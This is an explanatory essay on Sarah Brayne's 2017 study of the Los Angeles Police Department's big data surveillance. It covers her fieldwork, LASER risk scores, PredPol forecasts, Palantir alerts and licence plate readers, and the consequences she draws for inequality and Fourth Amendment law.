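# Sarah Brayne's "Big Data Surveillance: The Case of Policing" (2017)

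## The question, the police department and the fieldwork

Sarah Brayne's *Big Data Surveillance* (2017) studies how the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) gathers, links and uses large amounts of data on people. Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two and a half years interviewing and observing the department's staff, and published the results in the *American Sociological Review*. She argues that new data tools changed police surveillance unevenly. Some put numbers on judgments officers already made, such as who was dangerous, while others let the police do new things, such as trace the movements of people whom no officer had ever stopped. She ranks five changes by how far each departs from older practice.

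American criminal justice used statistics well before it used computers. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess built a model to estimate how likely a parolee was to reoffend. Patrol was slower to change. Brayne recounts that officers in the 1970s mostly patrolled at random and answered emergency calls, and that police gradually learned this had little effect on crime. Departments began to concentrate officers on "hot spots", small areas with a lot of crime. In 1994 New York's police set up CompStat, a management system that links crime statistics to police responses. Los Angeles adopted it in 2002, the year William Bratton, who had run New York's police, became chief. After the attacks of September 11th, 2001, the federal government paid local police to collect and share data because it now saw them as a front line against terrorism. In 2008 Bratton began working with federal agencies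 to see whether the police could forecast crime as well as map it.

When Brayne started her fieldwork, there was much debate about police data but little observation of how police used it. Supporters expected software to reduce bias and waste, while critics expected it to make old biases look scientific. Brayne calls the debate largely speculative. Most research on risk scoring in criminal justice predated the spread of big data, and surveillance studies had strong theory but few accounts of how people used these tools day to day. Sociologists of criminal justice had mostly studied the people under surveillance. The few researchers who had worked inside police departments, for instance to study CompStat, had finished before forecasting algorithms arrived. In The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), Brayne says she set out to "flip the lens" onto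 the police.

### The basic terms

"Big data" has no settled meaning, so Brayne offers a working definition. A data environment counts as big data if it is vast (often tens of millions of records), fast (new records arrive often and computers process them quickly), disparate (the records come from many institutions) and digital. "Disparate" is the unusual criterion. A well-known earlier definition uses "variety", but Brayne focuses on which institutions the data came from, because an address on a utility bill is unremarkable until it is linked to an arrest record.

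Dragnet surveillance means collecting data on everyone, not only on people under suspicion, as a camera does when it photographs every passing number plate. Function creep means using data collected for one purpose to serve another, as when a detective consults toll records kept for billing. Either can happen without the other, but together they make surveillance both wider and deeper, in Brayne's terms, because it covers more people and can follow any one of them through more institutions.

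Brayne also contrasts law enforcement with intelligence to describe the direction in which policing is moving. Law enforcement typically begins after a crime. To search somebody, the police need probable cause, meaning facts that give them good reason to believe that a crime has taken place. In intelligence work, analysts gather data in advance, look for suspicious people, places and patterns, and try to intervene before anything happens. Brayne argues that data tools push the police towards intelligence work. She adds that this shift began before the tools, since the Supreme Court had already made stops easier in *Terry v. Ohio*, which let officers briefly detain people on less than probable cause, and in *Whren v. United States*, which let them use a minor traffic violation as a pretext.

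The contrast is somewhat less clear in practice. Officers have always been free to watch a corner or ask a passer-by a few questions without probable cause. If Brayne is right, the main change is that police can now keep this information longer and link it to more data.

### Why Los Angeles

The LAPD is the third-largest local police force in the United States. When Brayne wrote, it had 9,947 sworn officers and 2,947 civilian staff, and it covers almost 500 square miles and nearly four million people. According to Life & Letters (2020), a University of Texas magazine, she chose the department because it was among the most technologically sophisticated in the country. It also ran international training sessions on big data for other forces. Brayne hoped its practices might indicate what other departments would do later. She names three circumstances that had put it ahead.

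One was a scandal involving Rafael Perez, an officer in the Rampart Division's anti-gang unit, who faced charges of stealing cocaine from an evidence locker and made a deal with prosecutors. He told them that he and dozens of colleagues routinely framed suspects, planted evidence and lied in court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. City of Los Angeles*, a history of the case that followed, he implicated more than 70 officers, and courts overturned about 100 convictions. The Department of Justice sued the city, and the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order that makes the parties' agreement binding. The decree governed the LAPD from June 2001 to July 2009.

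The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Consent Decree* required the city to build TEAMS II, a database that used records of shootings, other uses of force, complaints, lawsuits and commendations to identify officers at risk of misconduct. The LAPD was therefore ordered to assess risk among its own officers years before it began to rank members of the public. Brayne argues that the habit of sharing data and using it to manage continued after the decree ended. The court's *Transition Agreement* (2009) replaced the decree with lighter outside oversight, and the judge did not dismiss the case until May 2013, two months into Brayne's fieldwork.

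In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld a court order requiring California to reduce its prison population. AB 109, a state law in force from October 2011, then made counties rather than the state responsible for supervising many people leaving prison after non-violent, non-serious and non-sexual offences. Local police took on many of the checks. Brayne puts the extra load at about 500 people a month in Los Angeles County. Nobody left prison early under the law, as both the Los Angeles County Probation Department and the California Attorney General point out.

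KPCC's *LAPD Chief Beck*, a local radio report, put the LAPD's spending on this monitoring at $18.1 million for 2013, with more than 100 officers assigned to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prison realignment plan costly for LAPD, report says* reports that the teams rated the risk each person in their area posed, picked out those they thought most likely to commit new crimes, and visited homes unannounced. Because it had a limited number of officers and a steady flow of new people to monitor, the department needed a way to decide whom to visit first.

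The last circumstance was the LAPD's adoption in 2011 of software from Palantir, a company founded in 2004 with early funding that came partly from the CIA's venture capital firm. The platform links separate databases so that an officer can search them together. CNN (2017) lists licence plate photographs, rap sheets, traffic tickets and foreclosure listings among the data it handled. In 2014 Palantir also won the contract for the statewide system that administers AB 109, so the new law had created demand for the software. Citing Palantir as a reason for the LAPD's lead is somewhat circular, since the purchase is part of what needs explaining. The decree and AB 109 are more plausible causes.

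### The fieldwork

Brayne dates the fieldwork from March 2013 to August 2015 in her research brief, *The Emergence of Big Data Policing*. She later continued it for a book, so di Bella (2020), in *Book Review*, gives 2013 to 2018. She was a graduate student when she began and knew nobody in the department. She told Eil (2021), in *Bonus Episode 7*, that she started with a captain because she expected access to be easier with permission from someone senior. At the end of the meeting she asked for a ride-along, and at the end of the ride-along she asked for another name, a method sociologists call snowball sampling. In the first six weeks she got mostly refusals and unanswered emails, partly because officers took her for a journalist. Later they were inviting her to meetings and calling her after their shifts.

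Brayne interviewed or observed 75 people, and she went back to 31 of them between one and five times. This is consistent with CNN's count of more than 100 interviews, since 75 first conversations and at least 31 follow-ups make at least 106. She rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and sat with analysts while they answered detectives' requests and ran their own searches. Her interviewees within the LAPD included patrol officers and staff in Robbery-Homicide, Information Technology and Juvenile.

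Outside the department, Brayne interviewed people at the county sheriff's department and at the Joint Regional Intelligence Center, southern California's "fusion centre". Fusion centres are offices where local, state and federal agencies pool and analyse information. The federal government funded 78 of them after the 2001 attacks, and the one in southern California works with agencies including the FBI, the CIA and the immigration authorities. Brayne also spoke to federal officials in Washington and to employees of Palantir and of PredPol, which sells crime forecasts. She read police and military training manuals and the surveillance industry's own literature as well.

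From the start, observation showed Brayne things that interviews alone would have missed. According to The Intercept, a captain boasted in Brayne's first interview that the LAPD was at the forefront of technology. On the ride-along that followed, the officer worked from a paper printout of the day's forecasts because the laptops in the cars had trouble loading even a standard web browser. Asking different people the same question also helped. Brayne told Eil that a member of the fugitive warrants section might decline to explain a search because it was "law enforcement sensitive", while a civilian in information technology would simply describe it. She checked her descriptions with officers as she went, and says they generally accepted the facts but argued with her about the implications.

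The most useful feature of the design was that the LAPD's divisions happened to adopt the new tools at different times. One division in the Valley began using PredPol in 2012, and nine others had followed by March 2015. Brayne could therefore visit a division before and after it changed, and compare it with others that had not changed yet. This is much better than asking officers to remember how they used to work, but it is still some way from an experiment. Captains had a good deal of freedom over adoption, and she describes the early ones as "entrepreneurial", so a division with new software was also likely to have a captain who was keen on it. Some of the software's apparent effect may therefore be due to the captain.

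Fieldwork of this kind is good at showing what officers do with a tool and what they think they are doing, but poor at showing how common these practices and views are. For example, Brayne reports that "most patrol officers" said they already knew where the crime was, but she gives no count. A study of one leading department also cannot establish what is normal elsewhere. Los Angeles in 2014 may have been a few years ahead of other cities, or it may have been unusual in ways that never spread.

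Brayne also did not interview the people in the databases. Jamie Garcia, an organiser with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, told The Intercept that the work had been very helpful in uncovering what the LAPD was doing, then asked, "But then what?" She complained that academics discuss such findings among themselves and do not take them directly to the community. Garcia was criticising how researchers use their findings more than the accuracy of those findings, but the missing interviews do limit the evidence. The study can describe how an officer records a stop, but it has little on how the stop affected the person's life. Brayne did not measure crime rates or the racial make-up of stops before and after a tool arrived. When she writes about racial inequality, she is reasoning from the mechanisms she saw and from other researchers' statistics. Her observations also end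 at police contact or arrest. She told Eil that what prosecutors and judges did with the data was a subject for another project.

### Why the police wanted the data

Brayne sets out two explanations for why organisations adopt big data. On the technical view, they do it because it improves prediction, fills gaps in knowledge and makes scarce staff go further, or because they expect it to. On the institutional view, they copy what respectable organisations are supposed to be doing because this gives them legitimacy, and they may do so without evidence that the tool helps. The institutional explanation is plausible for a department that had recently been under a consent decree.

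Brayne's most striking evidence for the institutional view comes from trade conferences. Software sales representatives would demonstrate a product in another setting, usually a military one, and then ask whether the police would like something similar. She had expected officers to describe their problems and companies to offer solutions, but that happened less often. She concludes that the vendors were helping to create the demand they served. Inside the department, a captain told her that as forecasting spread he was starting to feel pressure to use it, because he did not want to be the last to sign on. A civilian employee complained that the LAPD went for "the sexy tool" without thinking about its purpose. In his view, the department was collecting more and more data, perhaps including everybody's Twitter feed, in the hope that "something good will just happen".

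Funding had a similar effect. Federal grants often paid for the software and then became part of a department's ordinary budget, which gave the department a reason to keep using the software, or appear to, whether or not crime fell. Drawing on Brayne's later book, di Bella adds that precincts sometimes looked for new tools because they had grant money left over.

The conference evidence is weaker than it first appears, because buyers cannot ask for a product they have never seen, and a tool that began in the army might still be useful to a detective. The captain's remark is stronger evidence, since the motive he gives has nothing to do with crime, but he is only one captain. The civilian employee belonged to what Brayne calls a vocal minority. There were also practical reasons for adopting the technology. Interviewees often mentioned budget cuts and staff shortages, and one supervisor valued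 the forecasts because people tended to overreact to a cluster of three or four crimes that might be noise. The monitoring work under AB 109 was also a real burden.

Both explanations are probably true of the LAPD, but interviews cannot show how much each contributes. A better test would be whether the department checked that its tools worked and dropped those that failed. In 2017 there was little evidence on this. Brayne found one published evaluation of Operation LASER, the LAPD's programme for ranking individuals and marking high-crime zones, and its authors worked for the firm that had designed the programme. PredPol had been tested in a randomised field trial, but the trial's authors included co-founders and stockholders of the company.

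## What the interviews and observation showed: five changes

Brayne found that the LAPD had begun to score individuals by risk, forecast where crime would happen, use automatic alerts, keep data on people who had never dealt with the police, and link its databases with those of other institutions. The list runs roughly from the least new practice to the newest.

### Risk scores

The scores came from Operation LASER, which the LAPD began in 2011 with federal money. The part that ranked individuals was based on the idea that a small number of people commit most violent crime, so the police could work more efficiently by concentrating on them. Brayne studied it in a low-income division with a long history of crime, where three officers and a civilian analyst ran it. They picked a problem crime, often armed robbery, and looked for people likely to be involved. Each day they went through arrest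 reports, traffic citations, criminal histories and field interview cards to draw up a ranked list of "chronic offenders".

Officers fill in a field interview card after stopping or talking to someone. The card has space for the person's name, address, appearance, vehicle, gang affiliation and criminal history, and space on the back for whoever was with them. The LAPD entered the cards into the Palantir platform with the time, date and location. A captain told Brayne that it was worth getting people "in the system" even if a card contained little of interest, because officers could attach later information to it.

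A person got five points for each of four things: a history of violent crime, a known gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every police contact added one point. Someone with all four had 20 points, and ten recorded stops would raise the score to 30, which would have put them near the top of the list. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, an early report by a team that included LASER's designers, the highest scorer had 31 points and the top ten all had more than 25, so each of them must have had at least six points from police contacts.

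An officer told Brayne that the unit added a point for each police contact because it needed "something to pull them apart", meaning a way to rank people with similar records. He said this was why officers should fill in a card every day they saw someone, instead of waiting two weeks to do another.

The result is a feedback loop, in which officers stop people because of their high scores and each stop raises the score. When Brayne asked an officer why he stopped high scorers, he said a man might have jaywalked yesterday and failed to use his turn signal today, and added, "So that's two points." He could also make a "consensual stop", which means asking someone to talk when he had no legal grounds to detain them. In his view, the cards showed who was active on the streets, even if they were not committing a crime. The Intercept quotes him as saying there are "a lot of chickenshit violations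 you can stop someone for".

The loop had limits, because LASER's designers counted only contacts from the previous two years, so old stops dropped out of the score. Brayne adds in The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir* that a person could come off the list after two years without police contact. That may have been hard to achieve. A file that The Appeal found online, from just before the department adopted Palantir, shows that officers stopped one man twice in a day on four occasions within six weeks. He gained eight points if every stop counted, but some may not have. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), department staff later said that a contact earned a point only if a gun was involved.

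The unit produced bulletins on people with high scores, listing their appearance, vehicles, criminal history and the places they usually went. These people were not necessarily wanted for anything. Brayne told The Appeal that officers understood this, and that the advice she heard was "Go talk to them, and you might catch them doing something". According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance report, the Palantir platform cut the time needed to produce a bulletin from about an hour to three to five minutes. Palantir told The Appeal that police staff, not its software, selected and vetted the people.

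The division had too few officers to follow everybody on the list, so it assigned undercover units to some of the highest scorers. Brayne calls this "stratified surveillance", which means watching people with higher scores more closely. One officer said the aim was partly deterrence. If he greeted a stranger by name, the man might conclude that the police were on to him.

The police had other motives for the point system besides efficiency. One officer recalled, somewhat vaguely, that federal regulations forbade the police to target people by race, and said the department also did not want to seem to be building a list of gang members. Others told Brayne that the points were partly a way to comply with the law. A score based on several factors looks more neutral than a list of gang members, although a person still got five points for gang affiliation.

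Brayne considers the points a small change from officers' own judgments of who was dangerous. This may slightly understate the change, because officers used to know the people they had dealt with themselves, whereas a bulletin let them recognise someone they had never met. Brayne mentions this wider familiarity but still considers the change small.

### Forecasts

PredPol's software was supposed to help patrol officers arrive before a crime happened. It uses a near-repeat model, which assumes that after a crime, the area immediately around it is at higher risk of another. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that reviews crime programmes, describes the algorithm as an "epidemic-type aftershock sequence" model, a term from earthquake research, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. The software uses the type, place and time of past crimes, but no information about particular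 people.

At the start of a shift, officers got printouts that showed the results as boxes on a map of their division. Each box is 500 feet by 500 feet, according to The Markup (2021), a news site that analysed PredPol's forecasts. Supervisors encouraged officers to visit the boxes when they had no calls to answer. Officers decided what to do there and how long to stay.

On one shift, the forecast led a sergeant driving back from the station with Brayne to go out of his way to visit a box. He did not think of the area as having much crime, so the location seemed odd and he wanted to see what was going on there. Most patrol officers were more dismissive of the forecasts. The Intercept reports that one group bought their captain a Ouija board to mock his faith in algorithms.

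When officers said they knew their area after ten years on the job, a captain asked them why there was still crime there. This is not a very good argument, since an officer can know where cars get stolen and still be unable to prevent it. The officers' objection is also weak, because knowing that a neighbourhood is bad in general is different from knowing which few blocks are at risk on a given night. Neither side offered Brayne a comparison of the two kinds of knowledge.

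Officers also suspected that the forecasts would let managers keep watch on them. On her first ride-along, Brayne was surprised to see an officer type in his location by hand. Every car had a device that could report its position every five seconds, but the department had left the devices off because the officers' union objected. After long negotiations, the department turned them on in March 2015 in Central, one of its four geographic bureaus. For most of the fieldwork, therefore, the LAPD relied on officers' own reports of how many minutes they spent in the boxes and could not easily check whether they followed the forecasts.

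Sandhu and Fussey (2020) found similar doubts among British police. For *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, they interviewed 40 members of four UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019. A chief inspector who was helping to develop forecasting software hoped that phones would one day direct officers to hotspots the way the Uber app directs drivers to passengers. He expected some resistance and suggested awarding officers points for following the instructions. Those who had used such software were less enthusiastic. The head of a digital policing unit complained that it forecast shop theft in shopping malls. Some officers planned to switch the software on and mostly ignore it.

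Some of Sandhu and Fussey's interviewees also worried about bias, which was not the main complaint Brayne heard on patrol. One pointed out that the police disproportionately stop young black men, so a forecast based on stop-and-search records would direct officers towards them again. Sandhu and Fussey report what people said and intended to do, so their study cannot show how often officers ignored forecasts. Brayne's ride-alongs are better evidence of that, though she did few of them. Still, scepticism in both countries makes it less likely that the Los Angeles officers were unusual.

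Brayne rates forecasting as another small change, an extension of hot spot patrols with more frequent updates.

### Alerts

In a query-based system, an officer searches for information, for example by looking up a licence plate during a traffic stop. In an alert-based system, the officer specifies in advance what to look for, and the software sends a notification when it appears. With the Palantir platform, an officer could draw a geofence, a boundary on a map, and get an alert whenever there was a new warrant inside it. Officers could also set alerts for a particular person, address or car and receive them on their phones. A new field interview card, a traffic accident or a photograph from a licence plate reader might trigger one. Brayne notes that the police previously knew where someone was at a given moment only if they were following the person, received a tip or met them by chance.

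One captain described how alerts might help with a series of robberies at medical marijuana clinics. The city is so large that a detective in one division may never hear about a similar robbery in another. The detective could ask for an alert on anything that combined medical marijuana, robbery and a black man six feet tall, and then get on with other work. "I like throwing the net out there," the captain told Brayne. The description fits many men, and somebody still has to decide which results matter.

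Other uses were narrower. An employee of the fusion centre said that before searching a house he could draw a digital boundary around it and learn whether a neighbour had a registered gun or a known gang associate lived there. A member of the Robbery-Homicide Division told Brayne about a pilot project that compared cases across the country by details such as weapon, motive and type of injury. The software flagged cases whose similarity passed a set threshold, so a Los Angeles detective might learn of a similar murder in Miami. The matching was automatic, but staff at an FBI unit chose which details to compare.

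Alerts supplemented searches rather than replacing them, and searches also became a source of data. One detective said that if an analyst in San Francisco ran a search similar to his, the system could notify him, and the two might find they were after the same person. Another looked up a name in a national database and showed Brayne how many times other users had searched for it. According to The Intercept, the name belonged to a juvenile. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," the detective said. He thought the number of searches was informative because the police would not keep looking up somebody who had done nothing wrong.

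The detective's reasoning is weak. A count of searches measures police interest in a person, and the police may have been interested for a bad reason or because the person was a witness. If each officer treats earlier searches as grounds for suspicion and then adds another, the count will grow without anyone learning anything new about the person.

Brayne calls the move to alerts a moderate change. Dispatch centres had long broadcast news of urgent crimes and suspects, so the software was partly a faster way to do the same job. But dispatchers no longer had to decide what to send, and one officer could now keep track of many people at once.

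### People with no police contact

Police databases have long held records on people with arrests or convictions. More recently, departments began to store data on people they had merely stopped. Brayne found that the LAPD now also held data on people who had never been stopped. Department and Palantir employees often told her that nobody was "in the system" without some contact with the criminal justice system, but what she saw contradicted this.

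Her main example is a network diagram. An officer gave her a real one, and she asked a Palantir employee to make a version that identified nobody. The diagram centres on "Guy Cross", a man with a high LASER score. Lines labelled with the type of link connect him to cars, addresses, phone numbers and people, including a sibling, a lover, a co-worker, someone who lives with him and someone the police arrested alongside him. The diagram goes only one step out from Cross, but users could extend it as far as their data allowed. Brayne calls the people around him the "secondary surveillance network". They need not have done anything or met a police officer, and an officer could set alerts on them too. CNN gives the example of someone who has a minor car accident with a gang member.

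Licence plate readers record far more people. The LAPD had these cameras on patrol cars and at intersections. They photographed every passing vehicle and, separately, its plate, and recorded the time, date and location. The police could add records from private firms, such as repossession agents. The Intercept reports that another reader was outside an emergency room. A sergeant explained that friends or relatives often drop off an injured person and drive away, and the plates helped police work out who the victim knew.

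Officers could check plates against lists of stolen cars, but Brayne says the most common use was to store the records in case an investigation needed them later. For example, after thieves took copper wire from three sites in the city, the police drew a circle around each site, set the likely time of each theft, and found the car by searching for any plate that the cameras had photographed at all three. The method depends on dragnet surveillance, and it works because few cars would pass all three sites at the right times.

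A second case involved more guesswork. Someone had left a body in a remote spot near a tourist attraction that had a plate reader. The reader had photographed three plates around that time, one from Utah, one from New Mexico and one from Compton, just south of Los Angeles. The police assumed the Compton car was the most likely and looked up its owner, whom the state's gang database linked to a gang at war with the victim's. This gave them probable cause for a warrant, and they searched the car and arrested a suspect. Brayne heard this story from a sergeant, and police officers naturally remember the searches that worked. She doesn't count the searches that led nowhere or to the wrong person, so the cases show that stored plate records can solve crimes but not how often they do.

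### Linking databases

Before the LAPD had the Palantir platform, an officer might search one system for a criminal record, another for a licence plate and a third for traffic tickets. The platform combined these searches, and more than 1,300 people in the region had trained to use it by the time of Brayne's fieldwork. One captain was delighted to see an icon for another database whenever he logged on. He mentioned public data on foreclosed properties, which staff had mapped against crime.

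Much of the added data came from outside the police. Brayne found officers already using data from repossession and debt collection agencies, social media, foreclosure records, electronic toll passes and utility bills. Staff told her they were still working on getting camera feeds from hospitals, car parks and universities; addresses from contact lens rebates; and the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who had called Papa John's or Pizza Hut. CNN also describes the pizza and contact lens data as sources that staff were considering. Reports of the study sometimes confuse the data police had with the data they hoped to get, but the study does not show that the LAPD was searching pizza orders in 2015.

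Los Angeles County had the most ambitious plan, an Enterprise Master Person Index that would give each resident who dealt with the government a single identifier and attach to it their records from law enforcement, social services, health, mental health and child and family services. County staff said the purpose was to provide better services. Brayne argues that the index would also extend the reach of the criminal justice system into the other agencies, whatever its designers intended. This is a prediction, since she did not observe police using the index. When she asked about legal limits on collecting and sharing data, an employee of the county's information office replied, "Consent is anachronistic", according to The Intercept.

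The linking was far from complete. CNN reports that some divisions did not use Palantir and some officers did not know what it was. A civilian employee told Brayne that people forgot about "the data guy", who had to do the dirty work of making records from different sources fit together.

Even with more data, a search could miss the right person. The Intercept describes a demonstration in which a Palantir engineer looked for a hypothetical man of average build in a black four-door car. He began with 140 million records and narrowed them to 2 million, then 160,000 and finally 13 people, before checking which of those had been arrested. To narrow the search, he assumed that the car dated from between 2002 and 2005 and that the man was heavy-set. If either guess was wrong, the search would have excluded the real driver and still produced a short list of names. Brayne asked what happened when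 the system produced a false positive, and the engineer said he didn't know.

### How far each change went

Brayne sums up her ranking in a diagram. Each change has a line from traditional to big data surveillance, and a longer black part means police practice had changed more. The black part is short for risk scores and forecasts, longer for alerts, and longest for the inclusion of people without police contact and the use of other institutions' data. She calls the last two changes fundamental. She chose the lengths by judgment because she had no unit for measuring the changes.

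The changes also depend on one another more than the diagram's five separate lines suggest. An officer who sets an alert on Guy Cross's sister, for example, relies on a database that includes her and on links to the records that mention her. The diagram also ranks practices by how new they are, not by how much harm they do. A man whom officers stop every week because of his score may care little that the police have always singled out certain people. But Brayne clearly places risk scores and crime forecasts among the less novel practices, contrary to accounts that present them as the main change big data brought.

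## The argument about inequality and law, and its reception

Brayne calls the effect of big data surveillance on inequality an open empirical question. She thinks that data could make policing fairer, but that the LAPD was using it in ways that could worsen existing inequalities.

### How data could reduce bias

The optimistic case draws on social psychology. People use stereotypes as shortcuts, especially when they know little about a person, and one common stereotype associates blackness with crime. An officer who could look up what a particular driver had done would have less need for that stereotype. Data can also expose police conduct. A department can blame one questionable stop on one officer, but records of thousands of stops may reveal a pattern.

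Brayne's fieldwork does little to support the idea that data replaces stereotypes. She gives no example of an officer who dropped a suspicion because a database cleared someone. More information also doesn't prevent officers from searching by race, as in the alert the captain imagined setting for a black man six feet tall. As for exposing police conduct, the LAPD left the location trackers in its cars switched off for most of her fieldwork because the officers' union objected. Drivers passing a licence plate reader had no such power to negotiate over their digital trails. Brayne adds that data surveillance is less visible to the public than a stop on the street.

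### Scores, forecasts and the wider net

One captain described the department's data work to Brayne as "just math". She argues that this apparent objectivity hides how much of a person's risk score comes from police attention. Her fieldwork supports this well, because the officers who ran the points system told her how stops raised a score. Dennis Kato, a deputy chief, later confirmed part of her account to The Intercept (2018). "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," he said, and he admitted that the system was not ideal.

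The points system was also unequal because of where the police used it. Brayne studied it in a poor division, where a man could have a high score while someone with the same history in a richer division had none. This contrast weakened as the programme spread. In a letter cited by CNN, the police chief wrote that 12 of the department's 21 patrol divisions used it by the end of 2016.

When discussing crime forecasts, Brayne relies more on other studies. Police records leave out many crimes, and estimates of the unreported share run from under 17% to over 68%, depending on the offence. The gaps are systematic. Officers are more likely to notice crimes in public places, people who distrust the police report fewer crimes, and research has found that police focus on black neighbourhoods more than rates of drug use and crime would justify. Forecasts based on these records may send officers back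 to places they already watch, where they will record more crime.

However, these biases could make a poor area look either more or less dangerous than it is, because heavy patrols increase its recorded crime while distrust of the police reduces it. Brayne mentions both over-policing and neglect as risks, but does not try to establish which was more common in Los Angeles. She also notes that forecasts are least biased for crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft.

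The police also collect data on more people than before, but unevenly. Licence plate readers photograph every passing car, but the police put them in areas with more recorded crime, so people who live there appear in the data more often. Field interview cards list a person's companions, so someone whose friends are often stopped is more likely to end up in a database. Brayne saw how names entered the databases, but she did not count how many came from each group. She relies on earlier research for the claim that stops fall unequally by race, class and neighbourhood.

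Brayne argues that even an innocent person has reason to mind being in a database, because a search can only pick out people who are already there, and the people entering and searching the data make mistakes. In the case of the body left near a tourist attraction, the owner of the Compton car became a suspect partly because the state's gang database already listed him. If that entry had been wrong, it could have made an innocent man look guilty. Brayne also cites a finding that courts wrongly convict black Americans of murder at seven times the rate for whites. This suggests that serious errors affect black Americans more, but it does not show that databases cause those errors.

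### System avoidance

Brayne is also concerned that people who fear the police will avoid hospitals, banks, schools and employers if the police can use those institutions' records. Her evidence comes mainly from her earlier study, *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), in which she set out to test a pattern that an ethnographer had described in a Philadelphia neighbourhood, where men wanted by the police stayed away from hospitals because officers checked the admission lists.

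Brayne used a survey that had followed a nationally representative sample of American adolescents into adulthood. About 15,000 of them, aged 18 to 26, answered questions about their contact with the police and courts, and 19% had at least been stopped and questioned. She compared this group with people who had had no contact, controlling for education, employment, drug use, gang membership, self-reported crime and many other factors. A second national survey, of about 9,000 people, added data on bank accounts.

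The best feature of the design is that it compares hospitals, banks, schools and employers, which have to keep formal records on people, with churches and volunteer groups, which mostly do not. If people with police contact were just less inclined to take part in anything, they would stay away from both kinds of institution.

People who had been in contact with the criminal justice system had 31% higher odds of going without medical care they thought they needed, 19% higher odds of having no bank account, and 31% higher odds of being neither working nor in school. They were about as likely as others to volunteer or join religious activities. Brayne also gives the medical result as probabilities, 30% against 22%, but 31% higher odds would raise 22% to only about 27%. When she matched people who had been arrested, convicted or jailed with similar people who had not, the gap was about four percentage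 points for medical care, three for work or school, and eleven for bank accounts.

She also followed the same people over time. Those who went from no contact to an arrest, conviction or jail term had 48% higher odds of going without needed care. This comparison rules out fixed traits, such as a lifelong dislike of officials, as the explanation, but not other changes in their lives at the same time.

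The surveys included no question about why people stayed away. Brayne acknowledges that employers often turn down applicants with criminal records, so some of the people without jobs were probably excluded. She argues that exclusion is less likely to explain the other results, because doctors cannot refuse patients over a criminal record and banks rarely turn customers away for that reason. But hospitals differ from churches in other ways besides keeping records, such as charging for their services. Fear of surveillance is therefore a plausible explanation for the pattern, but the study does not establish it.

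Later researchers have mostly supported the pattern. Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, used the same survey and found that avoidance was not specific to men of colour. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, they also found that avoidance was stronger in mostly minority communities, and that people whom the police had stopped were more likely to attend political rallies or contact officials. So police contact does not make people withdraw from public life altogether. Dwyer Emory and Sementilli (2025), in *Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement*, describe the link between criminal justice contact and disengagement from institutions as well established. However, *Police violence reduces trust in the police among Black residents* credits Brayne with finding that avoidance grew with the seriousness of the contact, which she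 had expected but found little evidence for.

The 2017 argument concerns linked databases, whereas the earlier study measured the effects of stops, arrests and prison, mostly with data from before the LAPD had the Palantir platform. Linked databases would drive more people away only if those people knew or suspected that the police could see their records. Brayne did not interview them, so her fieldwork could not test this prediction, though it is reasonable.

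### The legal argument

Brayne argues that American law focuses too much on the collection of data and too little on what happens to it afterwards. Her example, the Privacy Act of 1974, is not ideal, because it applies to federal agencies rather than city police and does restrict some sharing. But her point holds for the toll and debt collection records the LAPD used, which other organisations had gathered for their own purposes. She adds that police sometimes find it easier to buy data from a company than to collect it themselves, because private collection is subject to fewer constitutional limits and reporting requirements.

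The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts usually apply it to one event at a time, asking whether a particular stop or search was justified. Drawing on the legal scholar Daphna Renan, Brayne calls this approach "transactional". Surveillance has become "programmatic", meaning that it is continuous and cumulative, and sometimes starts without suspicion of anyone. One photograph of a licence plate reveals little, but an analyst Brayne observed worked out roughly where someone lived from a series of them, which showed the car often parked near the same intersection at night. Renan suggests that courts could look to administrative law, which governs how agencies run their programmes, as well as to criminal procedure, but Brayne leaves the question open.

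Accumulation also matters when police combine tools. They can lawfully use a risk score, plate records and a network diagram separately, so they can also use them together. Brayne argues that this lets them learn things that would historically have required a warrant. This is slightly too strong, since police could always follow a suspect along public streets without one. In the University of Texas's press release, *Big data may amplify existing police surveillance practices, study shows* (2017), she more carefully says "a warrant or one-on-one surveillance". Still, people had some protection in practice, because no department had the resources to follow everyone.

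Stored data also lets police search first and justify the search later. A member of Palantir's legal staff told Brayne that detectives rarely find a "smoking gun" but can now piece together a sequence of events. Brayne worries that an officer with a hunch too weak for a warrant could look for supporting data and then present the hunch as well founded. Forecasts might also make it easier to justify a stop. One captain feared that some officer would eventually decide everybody in a forecast box was "open season", which he said would be wrong.

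In *Nightmarish Implements*, a 2021 review of Brayne's later book, the law professor Galoob develops this problem with a thought experiment. Suppose the police have several facts about a man that together don't justify a stop. They feed the facts into a machine, which labels him suspicious. The machine has added no evidence, but Galoob thinks a court would very likely accept the result. He calls this "bootstrapping" and thinks LASER's bulletins came close to it, although they included an instruction not to detain someone solely for being listed. His argument is convincing against risk scores, which mostly rearrange what the police already know, but less so against plate readers, because the photograph of the Compton car was new evidence.

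Brayne also warns about "parallel construction", in which police build a second trail of evidence to hide how an investigation began, which may have been with an illegal search. She argues that new tools create more opportunities for this, but she did not report seeing it. Galoob says future research would have to establish whether it happens.

### Location data in the Supreme Court

Brayne argued that courts should revisit the third-party doctrine now that people leave so much data with companies. Under the doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in it, so the government can obtain it without a warrant. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about dialled telephone numbers. (A note in Brayne's article misdates *Miller* to 1939,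 the year of an unrelated gun case with the same name.)

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police conduct a search when they obtain records of the cell towers a person's phone has connected to. The Court reasoned that a phone goes almost everywhere with its owner, and that people do not share these records in the normal sense because modern life more or less requires a phone. It also objected that the records covered everyone, not just suspects, and let the police look back in time. Brayne had raised the same two concerns about licence plate readers.

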